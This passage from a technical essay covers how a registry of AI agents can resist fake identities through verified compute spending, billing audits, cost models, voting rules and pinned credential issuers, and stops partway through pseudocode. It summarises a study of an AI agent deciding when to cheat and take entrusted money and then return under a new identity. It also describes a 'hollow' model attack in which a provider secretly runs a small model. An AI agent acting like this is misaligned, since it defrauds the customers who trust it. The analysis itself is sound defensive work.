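A cryptographic proof of execution needs no trusted machine. The provider first commits to a model's weights by publishing a value that fixes them without revealing them. It can then prove that an answer is what those weights would produce. But these proofs are slow to make. Song reports that FlashProve, an efficient earlier system, took 71 to 93 times as long to make a proof as an ordinary eight-GPU server takes to process the prompt. Song's own system checks random samples of the computation instead. One proof for a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, still took 450 seconds on a GPU, although checking a proof takes about a hundredth of a second. At its default settings, the system also accepts responses in which the provider skipped just under half of the work.

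These proofs do not establish how much work the provider did. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider can declare a large model but fill it with weights that make most of it useless. Some layers pass their input through unchanged, and wide layers carry information in only a small part of their width. The provider can run the small model hidden inside and later produce a valid proof for the large one, which the paper's setting requires only for audited calls. If a registry valued computation by the declared size of the model, an applicant with a hollow model would get credit for computation it did not do.

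| Evidence | What it shows | Whom the registry must trust | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | Money moved to the provider | The bank or payment company | No sign that any computation took place |
| Provider-signed receipt | The provider recorded this usage and charge | The provider | The provider may be helping the applicant |
| Proof from a web session | The provider's website sent this information | The provider, and the notary if the registry is not the witness | The billing page may not identify the agent |
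| Hardware attestation | A known program ran on a protected processor | The chip maker and anyone with physical access | No sign of who paid |
| Cryptographic proof of execution | The answer is consistent with the committed weights | Nobody, for the calculation itself | No sign of payment or of the effort spent |

Receipts from independent providers are the most practical way to verify a minimum spend. The more demanding proofs mostly check whether the right computation took place, while the registry has to establish how much the operator spent on the identity.

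### How TokenProv ties a bill to the calls behind it

An agent may make many model calls for one task, often through a broker that chooses among providers. Checking each receipt separately can miss a false bill. For example, if an agent makes two calls at the same price, the broker could submit the first receipt twice and leave out the second. Both signatures would be valid and the total would be correct.

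*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a system designed to catch this. The user first signs an authorisation that contains a request number and a fresh random value. It also lists the permitted providers and models, the pricing rules, and limits on calls, retries and total spending.

The agent's software then gives each call a new identifier and passes it to the broker, which passes it to a provider. At each handoff the sender signs a record of the call and the receiver countersigns it, so neither can later deny the transfer. Each record contains a hash of the previous record, which ties the call back to the user's authorisation. The handoff to the provider fixes the version of the price list before the model runs. Both sides keep a copy of the signed record, so the provider can submit it if the broker leaves a call out of the bill.

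After running the model, the provider signs a receipt with the token counts and the charge. The receipt includes a *nullifier*, a value calculated from the authorisation and the call identifier. A second receipt for the same call would have the same nullifier, so the auditor can recognise the duplicate even if other details differ. The broker and the agent's software then sign the final bill, and a shared ledger accepts only one initial bill for each authorisation.

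The auditor matches the calls that providers accepted with the receipts in the bill. Every accepted call in the submitted evidence must have exactly one receipt, even if it later failed, and every receipt must belong to an accepted call. The auditor recalculates each charge from the usage and the agreed prices and adds any permitted fees. The total must equal both the amount on the ledger and the amount on the user's copy of the bill.

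Du and colleagues tested TokenProv with five models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Throughput was between 94.4% and 107.4% of the unprotected service's. Some results exceeded 100% because speeds on the shared machines varied, which also made any slowdown from the checks hard to see. In one round, the delay for one model was 43% above the baseline. Work other than running the model added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each request while the service was handling it. Each request contained eight model calls. With the smallest model, a request took about 19 seconds, and all the record-keeping and auditing for it took 152 milliseconds.

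In the security test, attackers altered totals, duplicated or removed receipts, hid calls, moved evidence between calls and substituted models. They could re-sign records with the keys of the parties they controlled, so every false record had a valid signature. TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attack queries, as did a simpler system that checked the handoffs and matched calls to receipts. A system that only authenticated individual records accepted the first attack in each of the 100 rounds. The test therefore supports matching calls to receipts, which a registry could do without adopting the rest of TokenProv.

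TokenProv can also require attested hardware or a cryptographic proof as evidence that the provider measured the usage correctly. The provider can commit to the necessary data in the receipt and produce the proof only if an auditor asks. For eight calls, this reduced the delay during the request from 1.2 seconds to 9 milliseconds. The proofs in that test covered the request's identity and the arithmetic of the charges, but not the running of the model, so the token counts still depended on the provider's honesty.

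Du and colleagues built TokenProv to check bills, so using it for admission is an extension. Their security proof assumes an honest user who might be overcharged by dishonest software, brokers or providers. In admission, the user may be the dishonest party and may want a higher bill. The design can still tie every receipt to an agent identity if that identity's own key signs the authorisation. The registry would have to add the month, keep its own list of bills it has already counted, and look for later refunds, because TokenProv stores corrected invoices as separate records. The proof does not cover collusion between the user and the provider.

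### When the money comes back

In *circular spending*, an applicant pays an accepted provider that they own, so they keep the money. If the attacker owns such a provider, all 1,000 identities can buy $20 of model use from it every month. The $20,000 moves between the attacker's accounts, and each identity receives a genuine receipt with the correct key, month and charge. If a payment company keeps 3% of each transaction, the attacker loses $600 a month, or 60 cents per identity, plus the cost of running the model.

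Even a provider the attacker does not own could, to win more business, return $16 of every $20 through a separate company and keep $4. The receipts would be the same, and no refund would appear on the account.

TokenProv's tests show that checking records against one another fails when everyone who holds a record colludes. When only the broker and the provider colluded, the auditor rejected all 500 false bills because the agent's software had kept a signed handoff that contradicted them. When the agent's software also colluded, all the records agreed and the auditor accepted all 500. In circular spending, everyone who holds a record benefits from making the records agree.

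Stronger evidence helps only a little when the attacker also runs the provider that bills for the compute. A bank record confirms the payment, and a witnessed web session confirms what the attacker's billing page displays. Attested hardware or a proof of execution may force the attacker to run a model, but the attacker still sets the price. If the computation costs $1 and the attacker lists it at $20, a charge recalculated from the price list is still $20. The registry can limit this overpricing by valuing usage at what independent providers charge for a similar model, though a hollow model, which looks similar but needs little computation, would defeat that too.

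The registry's main defence is therefore its choice of providers. It can require evidence of who owns them, and accept only those with many customers who have no connection to the registry. A provider that earns most of its income from applicants deserves particular suspicion. Resellers and brokers need the same scrutiny, because they can return money to a customer even when the company running the model is honest. These checks can't rule out a secret rebate from an otherwise reputable provider, so the registry can claim to have verified a charge, but not that the applicant permanently lost the money.

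### Proving "at least $20" without showing the bill

Detailed receipts reveal a lot about a customer's business. According to Song, the usage data that ordinary model services already return includes counts of reasoning tokens, use of stored input and level of service. A competitor could learn from a year of receipts when a company launched a product, how quickly demand grew and what discount the company negotiated. A full TokenProv audit can also expose the messages sent to the model, but only to an authorised auditor.

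The registry needs only proof that the month's final net charges reached $20. The simplest solution is for the provider to sign a short statement of this that includes the agent's public key, the month, and a unique number. This requires no more trust than an ordinary receipt, since the provider calculates the charges in both cases. If a provider offers only a billing page, the customer can prove the same fact from a witnessed session while hiding the rest of the page. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes this kind of proof as best suited to simple statements, such as an age or credit check, and a spending minimum is similarly simple.

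A customer who buys from several providers may want to prove a combined total without revealing the parts. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could do this. If the providers signed charges *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, with refunds *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the customer would prove that

Σ(*c*ⱼ − *r*ⱼ) ≥ *M*,

where *M* is the minimum. The proof would also have to establish that accepted providers signed the amounts for this identity and this month.

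The nearest existing design is for private API credits. Crapis and Buterin (2026), in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose that a user deposit money once and then make many requests that the provider cannot link to the user or to one another. Each request initially costs a fixed maximum, *C*, and the provider returns a signed refund for the unused part. To make the request numbered *i*, counting from zero, the user proves that

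(*i* + 1)*C* ≤ *D* + *R*,

where *D* is the deposit and *R* is the sum of the refunds so far. With a $100 deposit and a maximum of $1, for example, the 150th request requires at least $50 in refunds. The provider learns that the user has enough credit but not how much is left.

The scheme also prevents a user from spending the same credit twice. Each request has a number, which together with the user's secret key *k* determines a value *a*. The user hashes the message to get *x*, then sends the provider *x* and *y* = *k* + *ax*. One pair of *x* and *y* reveals nothing useful about *k*, but two different messages with the same number give two points on one line, from which anyone can calculate *k* and claim the deposit. The provider also receives a nullifier for each number, so it can spot reuse without knowing who the user is.

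A registry could not simply reverse the inequality in Crapis and Buterin's scheme. Users of that scheme want to include every refund because refunds increase their credit. An applicant proving a minimum spend would want to leave refunds out, and could do so if the proof used only records the applicant selected. Each provider would therefore have to sign one final net total for the month. The nullifier should depend only on the provider's record. If it depended on the agent's key, an applicant who managed to use one total for two identities would produce two different nullifiers, and the registry would not detect the reuse.

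One reply to the proposal raises the possibility that users could claim back their deposits after receiving a service but before the provider collects its payment. A minimum spend should therefore count only settled charges, never deposits. Another reply, in the discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits*, notes that a deposit on a public blockchain links the payer to the service before the first request. A former engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, warned that refund amounts, response lengths and delays could let a provider link supposedly anonymous requests. The engineer suggested offering a few fixed request sizes at flat prices, which would waste an estimated 20% to 40% of the cost but leave no refunds to analyse. Receipts could also come in fixed amounts, with a provider issuing one identical $20 certificate for each $20 of final charges so that the registry never receives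 the exact total.

Privacy can also make circular spending harder to find. If the proof hides which accepted provider signed the total, the registry cannot detect that one small provider is supplying receipts for hundreds of new identities. If the proof revealed the provider's name but hid the amounts and usage, the registry could still detect this, but it would also learn where each agent buys its model use.

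## Setting the minimum and how often it is due

A registry that can verify a $20 charge still has to decide whether $20 a month is enough to deter an attacker, which depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Margolin and Levine (2008) gave an early way to calculate this in *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*. Each pairing of an application with an attacker's goal has a critical value, and the attack is worthwhile only if the value of the goal divided by the cost of identities exceeds it. They proposed a recurring fee as a deterrent and argued that an attack may be expensive even where nobody can prevent it.

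For a minimum spend, let *B*(*n*) be the attacker's gain from holding *n* identities. Let *U*(*n*) be the *unrecovered cost* of holding them, meaning the part of the required spend that the attacker would not have made anyway and cannot resell or get back. The minimum deters the attacker if

*U*(*n*) > *B*(*n*)

for every *n* from one upwards. The attacker chooses *n*, so a registry that checks only *n* = 1,000 may miss a smaller attack that pays.

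### How much of the spend is a real cost

If the registry requires $20 of compute spending per identity each month, running 1,000 fake identities for six months costs $120,000. If it requires the $20 only at admission, they cost $20,000 no matter how long the attack lasts.

The attacker may also recover part of the money by using the model output in another business or reselling access to the model. If they recover 90% of the spend this way, they lose $2 of each $20, and six months cost them $12,000. A fee of $2 a month would deter this attacker equally well, but honest agents that already buy enough model use would have to pay it in addition to what they already spend.

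An operator that already spends $30,000 a month on compute can split that bill among 1,500 identities without spending more, though it would have to go to the trouble of opening the accounts. Those identities would supply 86% of the ratings if there were also 250 honest agents.

| Case | Unrecovered cost of 1,000 identities over six months | Per identity-window |
|---|---|---|
| $20 due monthly, nothing recovered | $120,000 | $20 |
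| $20 due once, nothing recovered | $20,000 | $3.33 |
| $20 due monthly, 90% recovered | $12,000 | $2 |
| $20 due monthly, operator already spends $30,000 a month | $0 | $0 |

One formula covers the monthly cases:

*U*(*n*) = (1 − *v*) × *T* × max(0, *nM* − *E*).

*M* is the monthly minimum and *T* is the number of months. *E* is what the operator would spend each month anyway, and *v* is the share of any further spending that the operator recovers. The operator with the $30,000 bill can keep up to 1,500 identities active indefinitely at no extra cost. Doubling the minimum to $40 would only reduce that number to 750. A minimum spend is a weak control against large compute customers, so the registry has to rely on its issuers to limit them.

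### How the gain grows with the number of identities

A small cost may be enough where each extra identity benefits its owner little. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) analyses systems in which participants earn an internal currency by doing jobs for one another. A false identity raises its owner's chance of getting a job, so if identities are free, the best strategy is to create as many as possible. But the extra jobs matter mainly to participants who seldom get a chance to earn, so a modest cost often deters everyone else. The incentive to create false identities grows as more participants do it, however, because those who refrain lose out.

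For the registry, suppose that complete control of a service's ratings would bring the attacker $50,000 in sales over six months, and that a partial share of the ratings brings the same share of the money. Then

*B*(*n*) = $50,000 × *n*/(*n* + 250).

With a minimum of $20 a month, an attacker running 1,000 identities for six months gains $40,000 and pays $120,000 if nothing is recovered, so the attack loses money. With 73 identities, the most profitable number, the attacker gains about $11,300, pays $8,760, and supplies 23% of the ratings. The minimum therefore reduces the attack but doesn't stop it. To make even the first false identity unprofitable, the registry would need an unrecovered cost of about $199 over six months, or $33 a month.

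The gain can also come all at once, when the attacker reaches a threshold. Suppose the registry gives a "recommended" badge to any service that more than half of its raters approve, and the badge is worth $50,000 over the same six months. If all 250 honest agents disapprove, the attacker needs 251 false identities to win the badge and gains nothing with fewer. At $120 each for six months, those identities cost $30,120, so the attack is profitable. Averaging the benefit over 1,000 identities would make it look unprofitable, because the average is only $50 each, less than half the price.

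The registry therefore has to compare the price with the highest value of *B*(*n*)/*n*, not with the average at some large *n*. An attacker with no existing compute bill is deterred only if

*M* > [highest value of *B*(*n*)/*n*] / [(1 − *v*)*T*].

For the badge, this again gives about $33 a month if the attacker recovers nothing, but $332 a month if the attacker recovers 90%.

Such jumps are common, because many methods for tolerating dishonest participants fail above a threshold. Gupta and colleagues point out that keeping false identities in the minority is critical for Byzantine agreement, where computers reach a common decision even though some misbehave, and for secure multiparty computation, where they compute a joint result from private data.

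### AgentCity's stake of a tenth of the value

A fixed $20 minimum is the same whether an attack is worth $1,000 or $1 million. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) instead ties the requirement to the value at risk. It proposes an economy in which agents with different owners vote on how to divide a large job, called a mission, and then bid for its tasks. To register, each agent deposits a stake equal to 10% of the mission's value, which is $10,000 for a $100,000 mission. Ten identities therefore tie up the mission's full value.

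However, as with any deposit, an undetected attacker loses only the interest. At 5% a year, that is about $14 for ten identities in a one-day mission. Ruan and Zhang call the 10% a rule of thumb. An attack that needs two identities would tie up only a fifth of the value.

AgentCity therefore also relies on confiscating stakes. Agents deposit a second stake for each task and lose a third of it if they are caught cheating. For some tasks, three agents do the same work and at least two must agree on the result. Ruan and Zhang estimate that this catches a cheat 80.5% of the time. To deter someone who could take the mission's full value, the stake must then be 1/(0.805 × 0.33), or about 3.8, times that value.

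The 80.5% chance of detection is an average over different numbers of colluders, assuming that each agent colludes independently with a probability of 12%. If each honest agent has an even chance of noticing a bad result, the chance of detection is 87.5% with no colluders and 75% with one. With two it is zero, because they outvote the third agent. The independence assumption fails in a Sybil attack, since one operator who wins two of the three places controls both votes and has no risk of detection.

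Stakes of this size also burden honest agents. For a $100,000 mission, a task stake of about $376,000 costs roughly $103 a day at a 10% cost of capital, while running the model costs between 10 cents and a dollar per task. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this may concentrate the work among well-funded operators. Their prototype requires a registration stake of only about $2.50, which they say is no meaningful deterrent where real money is at risk.

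### How often to require the spend

The length of the period matters most for short attacks. Suppose the attacker needs the badge for a single day, just before a large customer chooses a supplier. Under a monthly minimum, the 251 identities cost $5,020. If the registry instead required 67 cents a day, honest agents would pay about the same over a month, but the one-day attack would cost only about $170. A yearly minimum of $240 would raise the cost of that attack to $60,240, but a newcomer would have to spend $240 even if they needed the agent for only a month.

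A waiting period also raises the cost of short attacks. The registry could keep the monthly payment but count ratings only from identities that have met the minimum for six months in a row. A one-day attack would then cost at least $30,120. Honest newcomers would pay the same amount each month, but their ratings would not count for the first six months. The attacker could use the identities more than once after the wait, so *B*(*n*) has to include everything those identities can influence while active, not just one badge.

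### Counting votes so that splitting does not pay

The registry's counting rule determines how much an attacker gains by splitting a budget across identities. If all identities count equally, an operator who spends $10,000 a month gets one vote with a single identity, or 500 votes with 500 identities that each spend $20.

If votes are proportional to spending, $10,000 carries the same weight however many identities share it. But this favours the rich, since the operator with the $30,000 compute bill would have as much weight as 1,500 agents that each spend $20. Under equal weighting, it could get the same result by splitting its bill among many identities, so equal weighting limits large spenders only if they don't split their spending or an issuer stops them.

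Weighting votes by the square root of spending reduces the advantage of a single large spender, but it rewards splitting a budget across many identities. An identity that spends $10,000 gets 100 votes, only ten times as many as one that spends $100. If the same $10,000 is split equally among 100 identities, each gets ten votes, for a total of 1,000. The total for *n* identities splitting a budget *S* equally is √(*nS*), which rises with *n*. With a $20 minimum, $10,000 can cover at most 500 identities, which get 2,236 votes in total.

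More generally, if an identity that spends *x* has weight *w*(*x*), an operator gains by splitting its spending between two identities whenever *w*(*a*) + *w*(*b*) is greater than *w*(*a* + *b*). A rule that gives large spenders more than proportional weight removes this incentive but encourages separate operators to pool their money under one identity. Among rules in which weight rises with spending, only proportional weighting gives operators no reason to split or pool.

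### What a close vote is worth

The badge calculation assumed that all honest agents disapproved. If they are split 125 to 125, a single false identity decides the result. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) study this problem for two options in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*. In their model, each voter casts one vote for free and pays *c* for each additional vote, on a scale where seeing the preferred option win is worth 1. They look for rules under which no voter gains from casting an additional vote, however the others vote.

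Simple majority meets this condition only if *c* is at least ½, because a coin toss settles ties and one more vote then raises the chance of winning from one half to certainty. For the $50,000 badge, each extra identity would have to cost at least $25,000. Honest agents could not afford a minimum anywhere near that.

Wagman and Conitzer instead change how the votes decide the winner. If both options have votes and the leading one is ahead by *d*, it wins with probability

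min(1, ½ + *cd*).

Each extra vote then improves the chance of winning by at most its cost, *c*. An option that gets all the votes is certain to win. Wagman and Conitzer prove that no other rule that treats the two options alike and meets their conditions follows the majority more closely. If extra votes are free, the rule has to decide by coin toss even when the vote is 100 to one.

With enough voters, the rule almost always picks the majority's choice, because the lead usually exceeds 1/(2*c*), which guarantees a win. The registry is too small to benefit much. If an identity costs $120 and the badge is worth $50,000, *c* is 0.0024, so a guaranteed win takes a lead of at least 209 votes. A service that 150 honest agents approve of and 100 disapprove of has only a 62% chance of getting the badge. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extends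 the approach to arbitrary costs of extra identities.

The rule also assumes that supporters of an option do not share costs. If *c* is 0.15 and two voters face two opponents, the two allies can each buy an extra vote and raise their chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.30 for a cost of 0.15. A rule that withstands such deals must rely much more on chance. If *c* is 0.1 and each voter prefers the first option with a probability between one third and two thirds, such a rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time as the number of voters grows.

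A service can also cap an attacker's gain. AgentValve, by Zhang and colleagues, does this for payments by limiting how much a client can lose to dishonest agents, no matter how many identities those agents create. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the possible loss stayed bounded, and admitting a common payment cost about 4 to 21 cents. A high minimum is less important when a service has a cap like this.

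### The burden on honest newcomers

A higher minimum also keeps out honest agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a related problem, in which people misbehave online and return under a new name. Players meet at random and choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gets 2. Everyone can see what each name has done. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

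If players cannot change their names, they can punish anyone who has just misbehaved, and nearly everyone cooperates. If new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so newcomers have to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes exploit them. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does significantly better than this in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. The average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each round. When a tenth of the players leave each round, the loss is about 5%.

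An entry fee can replace these dues, so that established players can trust newcomers immediately. But a fee works badly when people differ in wealth. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a given sum matters a hundred times more to a poor player than to a rich one. Players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), so cooperation is worth about 10 in total, while cheating once brings an extra 1. The fee must be at least 100 to deter the rich player, but the poor player will not pay more than 10 to join. Friedman and Resnick conclude that the best fee will often exclude some people and still fail to deter the wealthiest.

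A minimum spend can be even harder on light users, because they may recover less of it than the attacker does. At the $332 a month needed to protect the badge, an attacker who recovers 90% loses $33. A hobbyist whose agent needs only $5 of model use has to buy another $327 of output and has no use for it. The registry could let applicants choose between showing $332 in receipts and paying a fee of $33.20. The attacker would lose the same amount either way, but the fee would reduce the hobbyist's extra spending from $327 to $33.20. Friedman and Resnick also prefer fees to time-consuming registration, because a fee transfers money to someone else while needless work benefits no one.

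Limiting how many identities can share a resource may burden honest users less than raising the price of each identity. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki and colleagues compared the two approaches for accounts that can share resources such as phone numbers. They measured how far the nominal cost of an identity could overstate what an attacker pays. Reducing this error to 1.2 by charging more for each identity would have made an honest account 2.3 times as expensive, while a limit on sharing would have left its cost unchanged. Loosening such a limit can make attacks cheaper. In the anonymity network Tor, raising the number of relays allowed per internet address from two to eight reduced the modelled cost of one attack by between 8% and 72%.

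### Making it costly to start again

A recurring minimum does little to stop an agent from cheating and returning under a new identity. The agent pays $20 a month under either identity and loses only what remains of the current month when it switches. To deter this, the registry needs an additional requirement at entry, such as a larger first payment or a waiting period.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent's choice between keeping its reputation and exploiting it for money. A better and longer record brings the agent more business. In each period, the agent can serve customers honestly and earn a fee *f* on each dollar of business, or take a share θ of the money entrusted to it. If it cheats, it may have to start again with almost no reputation and pay a fixed re-entry cost.

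A good reputation gives the agent more to lose, but also more to steal. When reputation changes slowly and there is no stake, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

θ > *f*/(1 − β),

where β is the value of a dollar earned next period relative to a dollar now. The right-hand side is the present value of the fees on one dollar of business in every period. If *f* is 6% and β is 0.9, it is 60 cents. An agent that can take 70 cents of each dollar is then more tempted as its reputation grows. If β is 0.95, the future fees are worth $1.20, and a better reputation makes cheating less attractive. An entry cost that deters a new agent from cheating may therefore be too low for an established one.

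Forfeiting a stake after cheating reduces what an agent can keep. In the model's numerical results, cheating generally paid over a smaller range of reputations when the stake was larger, or when a cheat had to start under a new identity instead of keeping part of its record. But a stake ties up honest agents' money, which makes extra business less profitable and can lead them to provide worse service. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. They model one agent that replaces its identity, so their results do not show what would deter an operator from running many identities at once.

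### Revising the minimum as compute gets cheaper

Suppose the price of a given amount of model use halves every year. If the registry sets its minimum as the number of tokens that $20 buys today, meeting it will cost $2.50 in three years. The attacker's six-month bill for 1,000 identities will fall from $120,000 to $15,000, before any recovery. The registry would have to double the number of tokens every year to keep the bill the same.

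A minimum in dollars avoids this, but it can burden honest agents more as model prices fall. An agent that needs $20 of model use today could do the same work for $2.50 in three years. It would then have to spend another $17.50 to meet a $20 minimum, which is an extra cost unless it has a use for the additional output. The registry can keep the minimum at $20 and lose some light users, or lower it and make attacks cheaper. Falling prices may affect an attacker who resells access much less, because the resale income per dollar spent need not fall.

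The right minimum also depends on the size of the registry. With 2,500 honest agents instead of 250, an attacker facing unanimous disapproval would need 2,501 identities to win the badge. If the badge were still worth $50,000, an unrecovered cost of about $3.30 per identity per month would deter that attack, a tenth of the earlier figure. But a badge from a larger registry would probably be worth more.

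The registry needs to recalculate the minimum regularly, using current estimates of an attacker's gain, the share of spending an attacker can recover, and what honest agents normally spend. It should not let admitted identities vote on the minimum, since an attacker who holds many of them would vote to lower it. In AgentCity, only the human owners and adjudicators can change the minimum stakes.

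## Choosing credential issuers and fixing their keys in advance

A company that already spends $30,000 a month on compute can meet a $20 minimum for 1,500 identities at no extra cost. To limit such a company, the registry needs issuers that restrict how many identities each customer can have.

The restriction does not work if the applicant can choose the issuer. An attacker could pose as an International Agent Licensing Board and validly sign credentials for 1,000 companies that do not exist. Suzuki and Abe (2026) point out in *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* that a signature establishes only that whoever controls the signing key signed the data and that the data has not changed since. It does not establish that the content is true or that the signer was entitled to vouch for it.

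Unchecked evidence may be no better than no evidence. In some agent registries, people who leave feedback can attach what they say is proof of a payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* flagged 92.6% of feedback with such a proof on the Base blockchain as Sybil, the same rate as for feedback with no evidence. On Ethereum, it flagged all 40 records that cited a payment or a task, compared with 41% of the rest.

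Li and Xia argue in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) that an organisation relying on someone else's evidence must judge it by a standard that the other party cannot both set and meet. The registry's own list of issuers provides this standard. According to Suzuki and Abe, a verifier can delegate signature checking, but it gives up the decision itself if it delegates the choice of whom to trust.

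*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a design in which an agent's name begins with the web domain of the organisation that vouches for it. The verifier downloads the organisation's public key from a standard address at that domain, then checks the signature, the dates and several other details. An attacker who buys a domain and publishes a key there can pass all these checks. Only the verifier's list of trusted organisations keeps the attacker out, and Rodriguez leaves each verifier to choose that list.

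### How to pin an issuer

The registry first has to choose an issuer. It should find out what the issuer checks before signing a credential, how many it gives each *subject* (the person or organisation that a credential describes), and whether it can recognise a subject that returns under another name. It should also ask how the issuer makes money, because an issuer that charges per credential has a reason to be lenient.

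Next, the registry gets the issuer's public key by a route that applicants cannot influence. A credential may include a copy of the key or a link to it, but the registry must ignore both. It could take the key from a signed contract, then confirm the key's fingerprint (a short hash) by calling the issuer at a number already on file. An attacker would have to interfere with both the contract and the call.

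The registry then records which statements the issuer may make. *SoK* (2024), a survey of trust in digital credentials, gives the example of an issuer with authority only over driving licences. If the registry pinned that issuer's key without restriction, it would also accept the issuer's claim that an operator is a registered company. Suzuki and Abe recommend recording the scope and date of each assumption of trust and who is responsible for it. If an issuer later proves unreliable, the registry can find the identities it admitted based on that issuer's credentials.

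Issuers also need to replace their keys. Rodriguez proposes that an issuer publish the new key before retiring the old one, so that both work for a while and no honest agent loses access. The registry still has to verify that the new key came from the issuer. Accepting a message signed with the old key is convenient, but a thief who has stolen that key can send one too. The registry could avoid this problem by obtaining a backup key at the start, which the issuer keeps offline, or by repeating the contract and the phone call.

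A thief with an issuer's key can invent any number of subjects, which leaves the minimum compute spend as the only limit. Short expiry periods don't help while the registry still accepts the key, because the thief chooses the dates on the credentials. Once the registry learns of the theft, it should reject everything signed with the key, except credentials that its own records show it accepted before the theft. Until then, it can limit the damage by capping how many new subjects each issuer may add. For example, if a company register normally vouches for 20 new operators a month, a cap of 60 a month would leave room for growth but stop a sudden batch of 1,000.

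The registry should be able to replace the signature scheme as well as the keys, because Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint December statement that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

### What to check when an agent presents a credential

The registry checks the signature against the key it has stored, and then that this issuer is allowed to make this kind of statement. It also has to establish that the credential belongs to the agent presenting it, because any service that has seen the credential could have kept a copy. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the usual test against impersonation, in which the agent signs the credential together with a fresh random value from the verifier. If the credential names the agent's public key, nobody else can use a copy.

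A dishonest service could still impersonate an honest agent to the registry by relaying messages between them. When the registry sends the service a random value, the service passes it to the agent as its own, then returns the agent's signed answer to the registry. To prevent this, the agent includes in its answer the name of the service it is trying to reach. The issuer can also write the intended audience into the credential, which stops other services from accepting it, but the issuer then learns where the agent intends to use it. Rodriguez makes this optional and recommends it for high-value transactions and sensitive data.

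Finally, the registry checks that the credential has not expired and that the issuer has not revoked it. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) proposes credentials that last less than five minutes, so an issuer can withdraw one simply by not renewing it. Each identity would then need more than 8,640 credentials in a 30-day month, and a short outage at the issuer would lock out everyone it vouches for. A registry with monthly periods could use monthly credentials and download a list of revoked ones every day, though it could then take up to a day to notice a revocation.

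Li and Xia add that status checks must still work during an outage. If the registry cannot get a new revocation list, it could use the last one to check existing identities for a few days and admit no new identities. If it carried on as normal, an attacker whose credential had just been revoked could benefit from blocking the list.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tests a system of this kind, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. An attacker posing as many hospitals could corrupt the model, so a program on a blockchain accepts credentials from only one issuer, such as a licensing board. Anyone may submit a credential on a hospital's behalf, so someone could resubmit one that has been revoked but has not yet expired. The program therefore rejects any credential issued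 before the hospital's most recent revocation. In the tests, it blocked this attack and every other attempt to use a false or invalid credential.

A separate test used a simpler version in which the issuer keeps a list of approved accounts. Fake hospitals made up as much as 60% of the participants, but the list kept them all out, so the model performed as well as it did without an attack. Several statistical defences, which look for unusual contributions instead, failed when half the participants were fake and had trained on real records with reversed labels. The results depend on an honest issuer whose key nobody has stolen. The system alone did not stop hospitals with genuine credentials from sending in corrupted work, but combining it with one of the statistical defences did.

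### Fixed lists, federations and keys from a web address

A fixed list gives the registry the most control, but staff have to update it. The registry can avoid some of this work by joining a federation. The registry then stores one key, perhaps that of an association of company registers, and accepts any issuer it can reach from that key through a chain of signed statements. Suzuki and Abe give OpenID Federation as an example of this approach and the European Union's Trusted List as an example of a fixed list. Raskar and colleagues propose a system in which groups of issuers can also vouch for one another.

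A federation can add issuers without the registry noticing. If it has 30 issuers and each allows two identities per company, a company that enrols with all of them can have 60. A lenient new member may also give credentials to anyone who asks. The registry can reduce these risks by limiting the kinds of statement and the total number of new subjects it accepts through the federation.

Downloading keys from issuers' websites makes them easy to replace but lets anyone who controls an issuer's website change that issuer's key. In Rodriguez's scheme, verifiers store a copy of each key and download it again if a signature fails. Someone who took over an issuer's website could publish a new key and present a credential signed with it. The signature would fail against the stored key, so the verifier would download the attacker's key and accept the credential.

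Suzuki and Abe also note that fetching material during a check makes the verifier depend on the source being available and may reveal to the source who is checking whose credential. Storing keys in advance avoids both problems, as does having the agent present a chain of signed statements with its credential.

| Method | Who decides which issuers count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of stored keys | The registry | Staff have to confirm every new key |
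| Federation | The federation's members, within limits the registry sets | One careless member can let in lenient issuers |
| Keys from web addresses | The registry if it lists the addresses, otherwise the applicant | Control of the website gives control of the key |

A registry with only a few issuers should use a fixed list of their keys. It can still check each issuer's web address daily and call the issuer if a new key appears there.

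### Tying the receipt and the credential to one identity

Suppose the receipt identifies its holder by account number and the credential identifies its holder by company name. An attacker could buy receipts from companies that use a lot of compute, borrow credentials from companies that use none, and pair any receipt with any credential. With 100 of each, the attacker would have 100 identities, even if none of the 200 companies could have qualified by itself.

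The receipt already has to contain the identity's public key. The registry requires the same of the credential, so that nobody can combine a receipt from one identity with a credential from another. Maleki and colleagues require computation to be bound to an identity, and this rule extends that requirement to credentials. Once the provider has signed the receipt and the issuer has signed the credential, nobody can move either document to another identity.

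An attacker can still pay for compute under a new key and rent a company's credential for the same key. The registry could make this harder by requiring the paying customer and the credential's subject to be the same company. The provider would then have to include the company's registration number, or a hash of it, in the receipt. This requirement would exclude honest operators who buy compute through a reseller, and would reveal more about who runs each agent.

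The following rule combines these checks with those for receipts.

```
admit(key, receipt, credential, answer, month):
    provider = stored_providers[receipt.signer]
    issuer   = stored_issuers[credential.signer]
    reject unless both exist
    reject unless both signatures match the stored keys

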